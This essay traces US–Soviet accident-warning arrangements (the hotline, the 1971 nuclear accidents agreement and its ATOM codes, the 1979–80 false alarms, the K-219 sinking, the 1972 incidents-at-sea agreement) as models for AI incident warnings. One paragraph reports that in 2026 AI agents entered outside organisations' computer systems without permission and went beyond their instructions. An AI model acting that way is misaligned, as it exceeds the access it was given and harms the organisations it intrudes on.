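# US–Soviet accident notification agreements as models for AI incident warnings

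## Why the two superpowers agreed to warn each other

Between 1971 and 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements intended to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a nuclear war. In the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, each government promised to tell the other immediately about certain mishaps involving nuclear weapons. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea set rules for warships and aircraft operating near each other. The 1988 agreement on missile launches required each side to notify the other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. All three dealt only with the danger that one side would take the other's mistake for an attack and retaliate, and none limited weapons.

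### How an accident can look like an attack

A long-range ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. A government that sees missiles coming, or thinks it does, has a few minutes to choose between waiting, and perhaps losing many of its own weapons on the ground, and firing before the incoming warheads land. Strategists call the second option launch on warning, and it makes false alarms very dangerous.

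American and Soviet negotiators argued about launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles when an attack is detected and before it lands, in 1970 at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons begun in 1969. Lambert (1973), an official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote that the United States had concentrated on weapons that could survive a first strike partly so that it would never need to launch on warning, which the Americans thought would make an unwanted war more likely.

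The shortage of time would matter less if each side could always tell a mistake from an attack. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident near a border, the government that owned it would know, or could soon find out, that nobody had given an order, but the government on the other side would know only that a weapon had exploded.

A radar alarm can be worse, because it can occur even when nothing has happened on the other side. Operators see objects they cannot identify. The equipment may be faulty, or they may be misreading it, and only officials of the suspected country can say for certain that no missile has left its silo.

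Warships that follow each other closely sometimes collide, and the captain of the damaged ship has to judge on the spot whether the collision was deliberate. If he opens fire, his government may hear about the shooting before it hears about the collision.

A missile test can also look like an attack, because a test missile and an armed one leave the ground in the same way and a distant sensor cannot show what the missile is carrying. A failed test may send the missile off course and towards the other country.

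A quick message from the government that knows the truth would help in all four cases, but only if the other side believes it. A government about to attack would have a strong reason to describe the first explosion as an accident, so the receiver needs some way to check the message. Independent detection, a party's ability to learn of an event through its own satellites, radars or sensors, provides one. If Washington's radars show one missile off course and nothing behind it, Washington has grounds to believe a Soviet report of a failed test. Independent detection probably also makes a report more likely, because a government that expects its rival to see the event anyway reveals little by admitting to it and would look suspicious if it stayed silent.

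### The hotline

Both governments had been proposing ways to reduce this danger for years before they agreed on one. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website, the Soviet Union first proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954. A conference of experts on the subject, held in Geneva in 1958, ended without conclusive results. After that, each side put its ideas into much larger plans for general disarmament. President Kennedy's programme of September 1961 offered advance notice of military movements and observation posts at air bases and transport centres, and an American draft of April 1962 added rapid communications between heads of government. The Soviet Union also asked for better communications in July 1962, but it would not separate this from the rest of its disarmament programme. The two governments therefore still had no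 such link when the Cuban missile crisis began that October.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing a settlement. By the time the White House had written its reply, Moscow had sent a second, tougher message. Khrushchev and President Kennedy ended up communicating through the news media.

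In December 1962 American negotiators proposed a set of measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time. The two governments adopted only the Direct Communications Link, commonly known as the hotline, and signed a memorandum on it in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Kennedy (1963) described it as "a limited but practical step forward in arms control".

Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow typed messages on teletype machines. The hotline was never a telephone, as Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone in the White House* points out. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit with a relay in Tangier served as a backup. The first messages went out on 30 August 1963. The Americans sent the quick brown fox sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet, and the Soviets sent a description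 of the sunset over Moscow. The Americans could not decipher the Soviet message at first, and technicians at both ends had to adjust the machines, according to History.com's *In Case of Emergency*.

The 1963 memorandum gave the two governments a hotline but no duty to use it. This was deliberate on the American side. The working paper of December 1962 had called it neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance all the situations in which a leader might use the link, and had only suggested keeping it for emergencies. The hotline therefore had no trigger, meaning an event or threshold that obliges a party to send a notice. A Soviet leader who learned in 1965 of an accident with one of his warheads could have kept quiet without breaking any promise.

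The public record of how leaders used the hotline is short. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 the United States used it to prevent Soviet misunderstanding of American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and the link was used again during the war of 1973. FAS concludes that the hotline has proved its worth, but on little evidence. Its two examples, from 1967 and 1973, both arose from wars between other countries, and neither shows how a leader would have used the line to admit to a nuclear accident. Drennon (1977), in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a paper the Pentagon prepared for the White House, noted that former presidents had chosen to release nothing about their use of the line apart from the 1967 exchanges, and that it had seen little use since. Drennon also reported that a message on the hotline got the Soviet leader's immediate attention.

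### The working groups at the arms talks

The subject of accidents came up again in Vienna in April 1970, when Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator at SALT, asked for joint and separate measures against accidental and unauthorised launches. He also wanted agreed responses if one happened, and protection against a third country that might provoke a war between the two superpowers. His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol, according to a telegram that the editors quote beneath *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation* (1970), by Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation. A patrol limit would have restricted what forces could do, and the eventual agreement has nothing like it.

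Meanwhile the White House had begun to worry about the hotline itself. The National Security Council's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), the minutes of a committee that prepared American positions for the talks, records Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, describing the hotline's weaknesses. It was slow, damage to its only American terminal could cut it off, and it depended on the third countries along its route. The committee agreed to propose a joint study to the Soviets. Kissinger argued for the study mainly as a way to get a result from the talks, rather than to prevent accidents. The two sides were far apart on the main questions, such as American nuclear aircraft based abroad and missile defences, and a study would mean that "at least one thing would come out of Helsinki", where the delegations were then meeting.

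The delegations set up two special working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on the hotline. According to the official introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), the groups grew out of a "degree of mutual concern" about accidental war that emerged in the early sessions. Kissinger's remark suggests that the wish to have something to sign also helped.

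By the summer of 1971 the groups had settled the major issues, and Nixon decided to conclude the accident agreement without waiting for the rest of the negotiations. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a directive of 4 August, authorised Smith to tell the Soviets that the United States would do so after consulting Congress and the allies. Smith's *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation* (1971) proposed telling the public that the two accords would have a "positive influence" on the negotiations still under way. Secretary of State William Rogers and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed both accords in Washington on 30 September 1971.

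Barnaby (1972), in *SALT and the Strategic Balance*, thought the two accords technical and minor, and saw no reason why the governments could not have concluded them without SALT. Nixon's directive supports this view as far as the agreements' content is concerned, since the accident agreement did not depend on any limit on weapons. The hotline negotiations of the early 1960s also support it. They made no progress as part of a disarmament programme, but took about six months once the Americans proposed the hotline separately. However, SALT gave officials from both countries a regular place to meet, and it is not obvious that they would have found another.

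The hotline accord provided for two satellite circuits, one through the Western Intelsat system and one through the Soviet Molniya II satellites, with several terminals in each country. The circuits did not start operating until January 1978. The two governments then shut down the radio link and kept the cable as a backup. In 1984 they agreed to add facsimile machines, which let leaders send maps and drawings as well as text.

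Even a reliable line could be too slow for the situations described above. Drennon estimated in 1977 that the Pentagon could get an urgent message of two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. Each side wrote in its own language, and the Americans took about ten minutes to translate an incoming message. If the Soviets worked at the same speed, one question and its answer would have taken about half an hour, as long as a missile's flight, not counting any time for thought.

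A protocol of 30 September 1976, which took effect the following March, let either government send a code word and a number in place of a full message. Both sides already held the agreed text for each number. The six numbers amount to a list of the accidents that the two governments thought most likely to be mistaken for attacks.

Three of the codes were for reporting trouble. ATOM 111 meant that an accident, an unauthorised act or some other unexplained incident might have set off a nuclear weapon. ATOM 444 meant that a failed launch had sent a missile without a nuclear warhead in a direction that the other side could misinterpret. ATOM 666 covered any other unexplained nuclear incident that might cast suspicion on the sender.

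The remaining codes requested urgent clarification. A government sent ATOM 222 if its warning systems had picked up unidentified objects, ATOM 333 if it had found interference with those systems or their communications, and ATOM 555 if it had detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wanted to know what the other side was doing. A government that received one of these requests had to urgently send whatever relevant information it had, but it could decide how much to say in reply to a report.

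So either government could use the link to report an accident of its own. It could also ask about something strange it had detected, without waiting for the other side to make contact first.

### What each agreement was for

Barnaby classed the two accords of 1971 as confidence-building measures, which make intentions easier to read without limiting weapons, rather than as arms control. Kennedy had used the words "arms control" for the hotline, and people still use the term loosely for all of these agreements. The distinction matters because a confidence-building measure works if the other side draws the right conclusion from what it sees, which is much harder to check than whether missiles stay under a limit. The 1972 and 1988 agreements also fit the definition, though they served different purposes.

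The 1971 agreement was mainly about accident notices, in which one party tells its rival that something has gone wrong, either after the event or while it is still unfolding. These notices are awkward to send because the sender may not yet know what has happened, and what it does know is likely to be embarrassing. Someone also has to decide that the event is serious enough to require a notice.

The 1972 agreement set rules for how naval officers should behave near the other side's ships and aircraft. A captain who followed those rules did not have to notify Moscow or Washington of anything. The agreement was valuable because it helped prevent dangerous encounters and gave the two navies a regular meeting where they could raise complaints and review alleged breaches.

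The 1988 agreement required advance notice, a message announcing a planned act so that the other side does not mistake it for an attack. The sender knows what will happen and has chosen the date, so sending the notice can become routine. The 1971 agreement also required such notice, but only for launches that would cross the launching country's borders toward the other party.

These differences affect what one can learn from the record. If two governments faithfully announce their missile tests for decades, that is good evidence that they can manage advance notice, but weak evidence that either would report an embarrassing accident, because announcing a test does the sender almost no harm. Similarly, a successful review meeting between navies shows that officers can discuss collisions after the fact, but it is little evidence of whether a head of government would use the hotline during a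 crisis.

Artificial intelligence has revived the question. In 2026, AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser or command line to act over many steps, entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. That September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warnings about AI incidents. The concern is similar to the one behind the 1971 agreement. A government that finds an intruder in an important network may be unable to tell whether a rival state sent it or an AI agent went beyond its instructions. The people best placed to know may work for a company in the other country.

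## The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The agreement Rogers and Gromyko signed in September 1971 has nine short articles. Articles 2 to 5 set out when one government must or may send the other a message, and Article 6 covers how to send it. Nearly every duty is conditional, and the conditions exclude most of what an ordinary reader would call a nuclear accident.

### The duties and their conditions

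Article 1 concerns safeguards rather than messages. In the text published by the U.S. Department of State, each government promises to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. A government satisfied with its safeguards could leave them unchanged, and the other government had no right to inspect them.

Article 2 requires each side to notify the other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon" and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The government that owns the weapon must do everything it can to make it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. Since this would make little sense for a bomb that had already exploded, a "possible detonation" presumably includes a weapon that might still go off, such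 as an armed missile launched without orders.

The condition about the risk of war excludes the most accidents from the agreement. Suppose that an American bomber crashes in Montana, and the ordinary explosive in one of its hydrogen bombs burns and scatters plutonium over a ranch. For some hours nobody can be sure that the bomb is safe. This is a serious nuclear accident, but Washington owes Moscow no notice, because the Soviets have seen nothing and nobody in Washington expects them to mistake the crash for an attack. If the same bomber crashed beside the Soviet border, Washington probably would owe them notice. The official summary, as the Federation of American Scientists reproduces it, puts this condition first: the two sides are to notify each other "should a risk of nuclear war arise".

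Articles 1 and 5 expressly leave the judgement to each government, but Articles 2 and 3 do not. On paper, then, whether there is a risk of war under Articles 2 and 3 is a question of fact, and one government could tell the other that it had got the answer wrong. In practice the government that had the accident decides, because it may be the only one that knows about it. Secrecy even weakens the duty to notify. The other side cannot misread an accident it cannot detect, so a government that hides an accident well can also argue that it had nothing to report.

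Article 3 requires a government to notify the other at once if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Again the duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Here the sender is the side that feels threatened, and its notice is in effect a question, since the objects may belong to the receiver. Asking is risky because, if the receiver really is attacking, the notice confirms to it that the sender's radars have picked up its missiles, or that its jamming is working.

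Article 4 requires each country to give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other. The Soviet Union did not have to give notice of a test missile that landed on its own territory or flew out over the ocean away from the United States. The 1988 agreement required notice of a much wider range of launches.

Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents". In these situations, each government must act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. It may also inform the other, or ask it for information, when it thinks this would help to avert a war. The right to ask was useful because a government could send a question without making an accusation, but the agreement did not oblige the other side to answer.

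Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the governments use ordinary diplomatic channels for the rest. The last three articles provide for consultations "as mutually agreed", unlimited duration and entry into force on signature. The agreement sets no deadline more exact than "immediately", and it has no inspections, no penalties and no procedure for deciding whether someone has broken it. Either government could decline to discuss a complaint, since consultations require the consent of both.

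### Codes and understandings added later

In 1972 the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in Geneva that reviewed how each side was carrying out the SALT treaties. The Commission also gave them a regular place to discuss the 1971 agreement, and officials negotiated the 1976 protocol, with its ATOM codes, there.

The protocol added the missing duty to answer a question, but it also confirmed that the sender had much discretion over what to report. As reproduced by Drennon, the clause on a failed launch of an unarmed missile required a notice only if the launching side judged both that the other side could misinterpret the missile's path and that a notice was warranted. A government could therefore watch its own unarmed missile stray towards the other country and decide to say nothing, without breaking the protocol.

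The Pentagon prepared to use the codes. Its procedures of February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, include a "NUCFLASH" conference among the emergency calls that required staff to notify senior officials. According to the Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the 1976 protocol itself may have been entirely secret until the Jimmy Carter Presidential Library released it in 2013.

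The Commission's work depended on relations between the two governments. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes it as particularly active under President Carter. During President Reagan's first term, from 1981 to 1985, the administration played down its role, and public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion there harder. American and Soviet officials still signed two "common understandings" at the end of its spring 1985 session, one on the treaty limiting missile defences and the other on the 1971 agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'*.

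By the early 1980s, some people in Washington were also worried about nuclear terrorism, which the 1971 text handles badly. A bomb set off by terrorists would count as an "unexplained incident" under Article 2, but the article assumes that one of the two governments owns the weapon and can explain what happened. If the terrorists had built the bomb or stolen it from a third country, neither government would know much, and each might suspect the other. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that the two sides keep in close contact during such incidents. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the senators wanted these exchanges to be voluntary.

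In a 1987 protocol, the governments agreed to send the launch notices required by Article 4 through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange treaty notifications. Launch notices are the only predictable kind of notice under the agreement. The United Nations digital library has a copy of the protocol.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Article 3 had its best-documented test in the autumn of 1979, when American warning systems twice reported Soviet missiles that did not exist. At four in the morning on 3 October, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that an Air Force warning system had detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes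 he had left. The hotline could hardly have helped him, because even a short American message took about five minutes to reach Moscow.

The second alarm was much worse. On 9 November, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US–Canadian headquarters in Colorado that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. So did screens at the Pentagon and at bomber force headquarters. Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff, later wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

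Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow passed into the live warning display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The press had wrongly reported that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. During the alert, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure.

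Nobody in Washington appears to have told Moscow. After American newspapers carried the story, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter an oral message through his ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Later accounts, including the National Security Archive's, date its delivery to 14 November, but a report to Carter dated 13 November, which the Archive has posted, describes Dobrynin's visit as taking place that day. Brezhnev called the false alarm "fraught with a tremendous danger" and said that "there should be no errors in such matters". He was especially concerned by reports that nobody had told Carter, the secretary of defence or any other responsible official.

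Those reports were partly wrong, and American officials were partly to blame. Sources had told the *New York Times* that the warning was not urgent enough to notify top officials, although Brzezinski had been on the telephone throughout. An early notice from Washington would have given Brezhnev a better account than the newspapers did. It would also have confirmed that Carter had not heard about the warning until later, which may be one reason nobody wanted to send it.

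American officials disagreed about Brezhnev's motives. Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, called his message "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". NATO was due to decide in December whether to put new medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Odom thought the Soviets wanted to frighten the public there. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Washington could not really fault the Soviets for worrying. In a State Department memorandum of 16 November, he pointed out that false alerts of this kind were not rare and asked whether Americans would also be concerned if they learned of a similar alert in the Soviet Union. The two views are compatible, since Brezhnev could have been alarmed and still have seen an opportunity.

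Washington briefed its allies before it answered Moscow. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent to NATO on 28 November, explained the cause of the alarm and assured the allies that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. The department feared that the Soviets would use the incident to "cast unwarranted doubt on the reliability of our nuclear control". Even the account given to allies contained errors. It attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert that, as the political scientist Scott Sagan has shown, did not happen, and it left out the president's command aircraft. The six-minute figure is also hard to reconcile with documents the National Security Archive published later, according to which 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under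 way.

The United States answered Brezhnev on 4 December, three weeks after his message. A State Department official delivered the reply to a Soviet diplomat, instead of Carter replying to Brezhnev directly. It called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Shulman had objected to the wording as gratuitously insulting, and Vance, the secretary of state, had approved it by accident. On 19 December the Soviets replied that they had raised the matter out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted an argument.

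It is unclear whether Article 3 obliged the United States to notify Moscow of the November alarm. A lawyer could argue that it did not, because the radars and satellites had detected nothing and the missiles were only test data. But Article 3 would be useless if it applied only after someone had established that the objects were real. For several minutes, officers could not explain the missiles on their displays, and the national security adviser was preparing to recommend retaliation, which surely "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". On this reading, Washington should have notified Moscow while the alarm lasted.

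The agreement imposed a much weaker duty once the alarm was over. Article 3 requires immediate notice of a dangerous event, but the danger had passed before anyone in Washington was free to write to Moscow. The Soviets wanted an explanation afterwards, which nothing in the agreement clearly required. Brezhnev could have asked for one under Article 5. If he had sent the code for an unexplained nuclear incident over the hotline, the protocol would have obliged Washington to reply urgently. He complained through his ambassador instead, and the Americans were slow to reply. The Archive's account of the exchange, which goes through the documents one by one, never mentions the 1971 agreement.

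More false alarms followed in the summer of 1980. On 3 June a faulty 46-cent computer chip at NORAD replaced zeros with 2s in routine messages, which then showed two and later 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, and the same thing happened three days later. Gromyko brought up the alarms with the American ambassador in Moscow. When Dobrynin also asked about them, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie answered that there was no danger of war because people checked the signals.

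Muskie's answer covered only the American side. Journalists had asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing to fly might raise their own alert, which the Americans would then see. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A notice could have helped here, because the Soviets could see the bombers but had no way of knowing about the faulty chip.

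Article 4 had a smaller test in March 1980, when American sensors detected missile launches from the Kurile Islands, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, described the launches as "not unusual". But one missile's "fan", the area it might be heading for, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so NORAD and the Pentagon called an emergency conference. The Soviets owed Washington advance notice if they had planned to send the missile that way, but more likely the planned path lay elsewhere and the duty did not apply. The Americans still had to react to every place the missile could reach.

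### The loss of K-219

The clearest example of one side promptly telling the other about an accident came in October 1986. On 3 October, missile fuel leaked and exploded in a launch tube aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine patrolling the Atlantic near Bermuda with 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads. Three men died at first, and the crew had to shut down the reactors by hand. A Soviet merchant ship tried to tow the submarine, but the tow line broke, and K-219 sank on 6 October.

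The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent Reagan a message while the submarine was still afloat. National Security Archive (2016), which published the Soviet leadership's discussion of the accident, dates the message to 3 October. Reagan (1986) recorded it in *Diary Entry* on the 4th: "Message was from Gorbachev. Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The diary is probably the better guide to when Reagan heard, which would be about a day after the explosion. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, Reagan had the message two hours before the Soviet news agency TASS reported the fire. Moscow assured him that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental missile launch.

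These were the right things to tell him, because an explosion on a missile submarine a few hundred miles from the American coast could have looked like a failed launch or the start of a real one. The Americans could check part of the message because they had aircraft in the area and could see a damaged submarine on the surface with Soviet ships around it. They thanked Gorbachev, offered help and told him their aircraft would be nearby.

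Gorbachev's colleagues were less relaxed when they met on 6 October. Peck (2019), in *In 1986 a Russian Submarine with 27 Nuclear Missiles Sank And Exploded*, quotes Gorbachev asking whether sabotage could explain the loss. The head of the navy, Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, replied that he had no data to support this. They also worried that the Americans would raise the wreck, as the CIA had tried to do with another Soviet submarine in 1974. The defence minister said the crew might have left secret material on board because they had expected to save the ship. The Soviet leaders kept talking to Washington even though they half suspected it of causing the accident.

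The message was probably not a notice under the 1971 agreement. If Moscow's assurance was true and no warhead could explode, the accident did not involve a "possible detonation", and Article 2 did not apply. The message fits much better under Article 5, which let either side inform the other whenever it thought this would help. But the leaders do not seem to have had the agreement in mind. Gorbachev proposed to send further information to the Americans, the International Atomic Energy Agency and TASS, "as we did the last time". Neither the agency nor TASS has any role in the 1971 agreement. Gromyko, who had signed it, said at the meeting that Soviet citizens should hear the news as well.

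The Archive attributes the Soviet openness to the damage that secrecy over the Chernobyl accident had done earlier that year, and to the upcoming summit between Gorbachev and Reagan in Iceland. Both explanations are convincing, and they make K-219 weak evidence that a written duty to notify produces notices, because the agreement had been in force for 15 years and this was the first time Moscow had publicly reported such an accident straight away. Politics seems to have mattered at least as much in 1979, when American officials did not want to admit a failure of their warning system a month before the NATO vote.

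### Why no accident notice is publicly known

There seems to be no public record of a notice sent under Article 2 or Article 3. For Article 2, the simplest explanation is that nothing ever met its conditions. It covers only accidents in which a weapon might explode and the other side might respond with war, which should be extremely rare. K-219 came close to meeting the second condition but apparently not the first.

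That explanation does not work for Article 3. American warning systems reported missiles in October 1979, November 1979 and June 1980, and at least once a senior official thought that war had begun. If these events did not qualify, probably nothing short of a real attack would.

Another possibility is that the governments sent notices and kept them secret. They hid the 1976 protocol for more than three decades, and past presidents had said almost nothing about their use of the hotline, so a missing record is weak evidence that no notice was sent. But secrecy cannot explain the lack of a known notice from November 1979. Brezhnev would not have written to Carter about "reports" of an alarm if Washington had already told him, and the American officials who argued over the reply had every reason to mention a notice if there had been one. The Soviet side is much harder to judge, because Soviet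 warning officers may have had false alarms that Moscow never disclosed.

The record of official complaints does not help much either. In December 1985 the Reagan administration published a list of agreements that it accused the Soviets of violating, which the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260* reproduces. The list includes treaties on missile defence, nuclear testing and biological weapons, but not the 1971 agreement. Washington was looking hard for Soviet violations at the time, so the omission is some evidence that it knew of no flagrant one. But it could only complain about accidents it knew about, and the Soviets could have answered that they had seen no risk of war.

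For false alarms, at least, the most likely explanation is that the two governments did not use the agreement. A government that reports a false alarm admits to its rival that its warning system has failed, and it has to do so in the few minutes when its officers are trying to find out whether they are under attack. If it waits until they know the alarm was false, the risk of war has passed, and it can conveniently interpret the agreement as no longer requiring a report.

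## The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

John Warner, the US secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet Navy, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA) in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Collisions were an easier subject for an agreement than false alarms because both navies knew at once when their warships collided, whereas a government could keep a false alarm to itself.

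### Collisions and close passes

In the 1950s most of the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate Soviet radars, and the Soviets shot some of them down. More than a hundred airmen died, according to McKinney's (2019) review of *Incidents at Sea*, by the American naval historian David Winkler. These flights became less frequent after 1960, when satellites could do much of the surveillance.

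In July 1960 an American submarine fired a Polaris ballistic missile from under water, and the Soviet Union responded by giving its navy a higher priority. It first sent spy ships disguised as trawlers, which followed American aircraft carriers closely and often got in their way. Some of them collided with American ships, but they were unarmed, so a collision was unlikely to turn into a battle. By the late 1960s Soviet warships were also following and obstructing the carriers.

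*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012), which argues against a similar agreement with China, describes nearly a decade in which ships deliberately bumped each other, aircraft flew low over decks and Soviet forces staged mock attacks on American ships. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to keep them away from an aircraft carrier during flight operations. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

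Pedrozo dates the Walker collision to two weeks before the Tu-16 crash, but McKinney puts the Sea of Japan confrontations in 1967. McKinney's date is more likely, because the United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968 and, according to the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its commanders, did so after a series of incidents in that sea. The instruction dates the proposal to April, while the Federation of American Scientists dates it to March.

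The Soviet government did not accept until November 1970. Meanwhile, in April 1970, a Soviet warship and an American destroyer had a serious collision, one of two that William Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* mentions. The other was in October 1971. McKinney suggests that the Soviets also feared that their own young and inexperienced officers might rashly start a confrontation between the superpowers.

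### Two rounds of talks

The delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith says they needed only two sessions of nine days because naval staffs did the work, treated it as a practical matter and kept politics out of it. The delegations also had a deadline, because during the week of the first round the two governments announced that Nixon would visit Moscow in May 1972. The second round took place only days before he left.

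One important disagreement remained. The Soviets wanted the agreement to specify minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct in line with the Rules of the Road, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. According to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question later.

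The two sides have never settled whether the agreement should set fixed distances. With a fixed distance, anyone with a radar could prove a breach. A general rule covers situations that nobody thought of in 1972, but two captains can honestly disagree about what it forbids. Russian officials were still complaining in 2016 and 2017 that the agreement named no distances. Moss thinks they may be right, because radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure. American commanders also have a duty to defend their ships against clear hostile intent, and it is hard to say when a jet flying very low and fast towards a ship shows such intent.

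### What the rules require

The 1972 agreement requires commanders to strictly follow the letter and the spirit of the Rules of the Road. The U.S. Navy points out that those rules do not fully cover ships that follow other ships to watch them, and that no internationally recognised rules existed for military aircraft flying near ships or each other. Most of the agreement fills these two gaps.

The agreement requires ships near one another to stay well clear and not to interfere with ships that are sailing in formation, launching or landing aircraft, or taking on supplies at sea. Disrupting a carrier's flight operations, as Soviet ships had tried to do in the Walker incident, would break this rule.

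Ships watching other ships must keep far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, and must not manoeuvre in ways "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". The two navies thus accepted that they would go on spying on each other, so an American captain followed by a Soviet trawler could object to how it was sailing but not to its presence.

The agreement also bans simulated attacks. Crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, because the other captain cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one until it is too late. Crews must not launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their navigation bridges. Pilots must use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach the other side's ships and aircraft. They must not make mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything dangerous near them. By 2008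 the American navy's list of forbidden acts also included the harmful use of lasers and deliberate interference with communications.

Ships must use recognised signals when in sight of each other. In 1974 the two navies added their own code, which ships can send by flag, flashing light or radio. A captain can use it to signal his intentions to a nearby ship, without waiting for anyone in Washington or Moscow.

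The agreement also requires advance notice, normally three to five days, of any planned action that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides give this notice through the ordinary public warnings to sailors and pilots, so everyone in the area receives it.

### What the agreement left out

The rules cover submarines only on the surface. Ships exercising with a submerged submarine must signal that it is there, but the agreement has no rules for one submerged submarine meeting another. The Americans insisted on this limit, according to Smith. They probably did so because a submarine can follow another only while hidden, and having to signal would have given it away. The gap mattered because some of those submarines carried nuclear missiles, and a crew that hits something under water cannot see what it was.

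The 1972 agreement also did not cover merchant ships and fishing boats. At their first review meeting, the two navies negotiated a protocol, which they signed on 22 May 1973. Each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The protocol gave civilian crews no duties, but the two governments had to tell them about the rules. According to *Will Russia Dial Back the Incidents at Sea?* (Fahey, 2017), an exchange of diplomatic notes in 1998 extended further protection to civilian ships and aircraft.

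The rules were also limited to the high seas and did not cover a country's territorial waters, the strip of sea along its coast. Two Soviet warships rammed two American ones in such waters in 1988.

### The attachés and the annual review

Complaints go through the naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital. Under the American instruction of 2008, a captain who thinks a Russian ship has broken the rules promptly reports it by message. The chief of naval operations, the head of the US Navy, can soon raise it with the Russian attaché. The instruction states that these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", which must go through diplomatic channels. An admiral can therefore complain about a dangerous turn without committing his government to a public dispute.

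A detailed written report follows within 15 working days. It should include a chronology with signals, positions and speeds, a chart reconstructing the ships' movements, and photographs or film. Video is "by far the most convincing evidence", especially if it shows part of the American ship in the foreground so viewers can judge the distance. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are of limited use. American crews must also report when the Russians accuse them of a breach. Most of this material does not need to be secret. The US Navy keeps it for the annual review, where delegations from the two navies go through the year's incidents.

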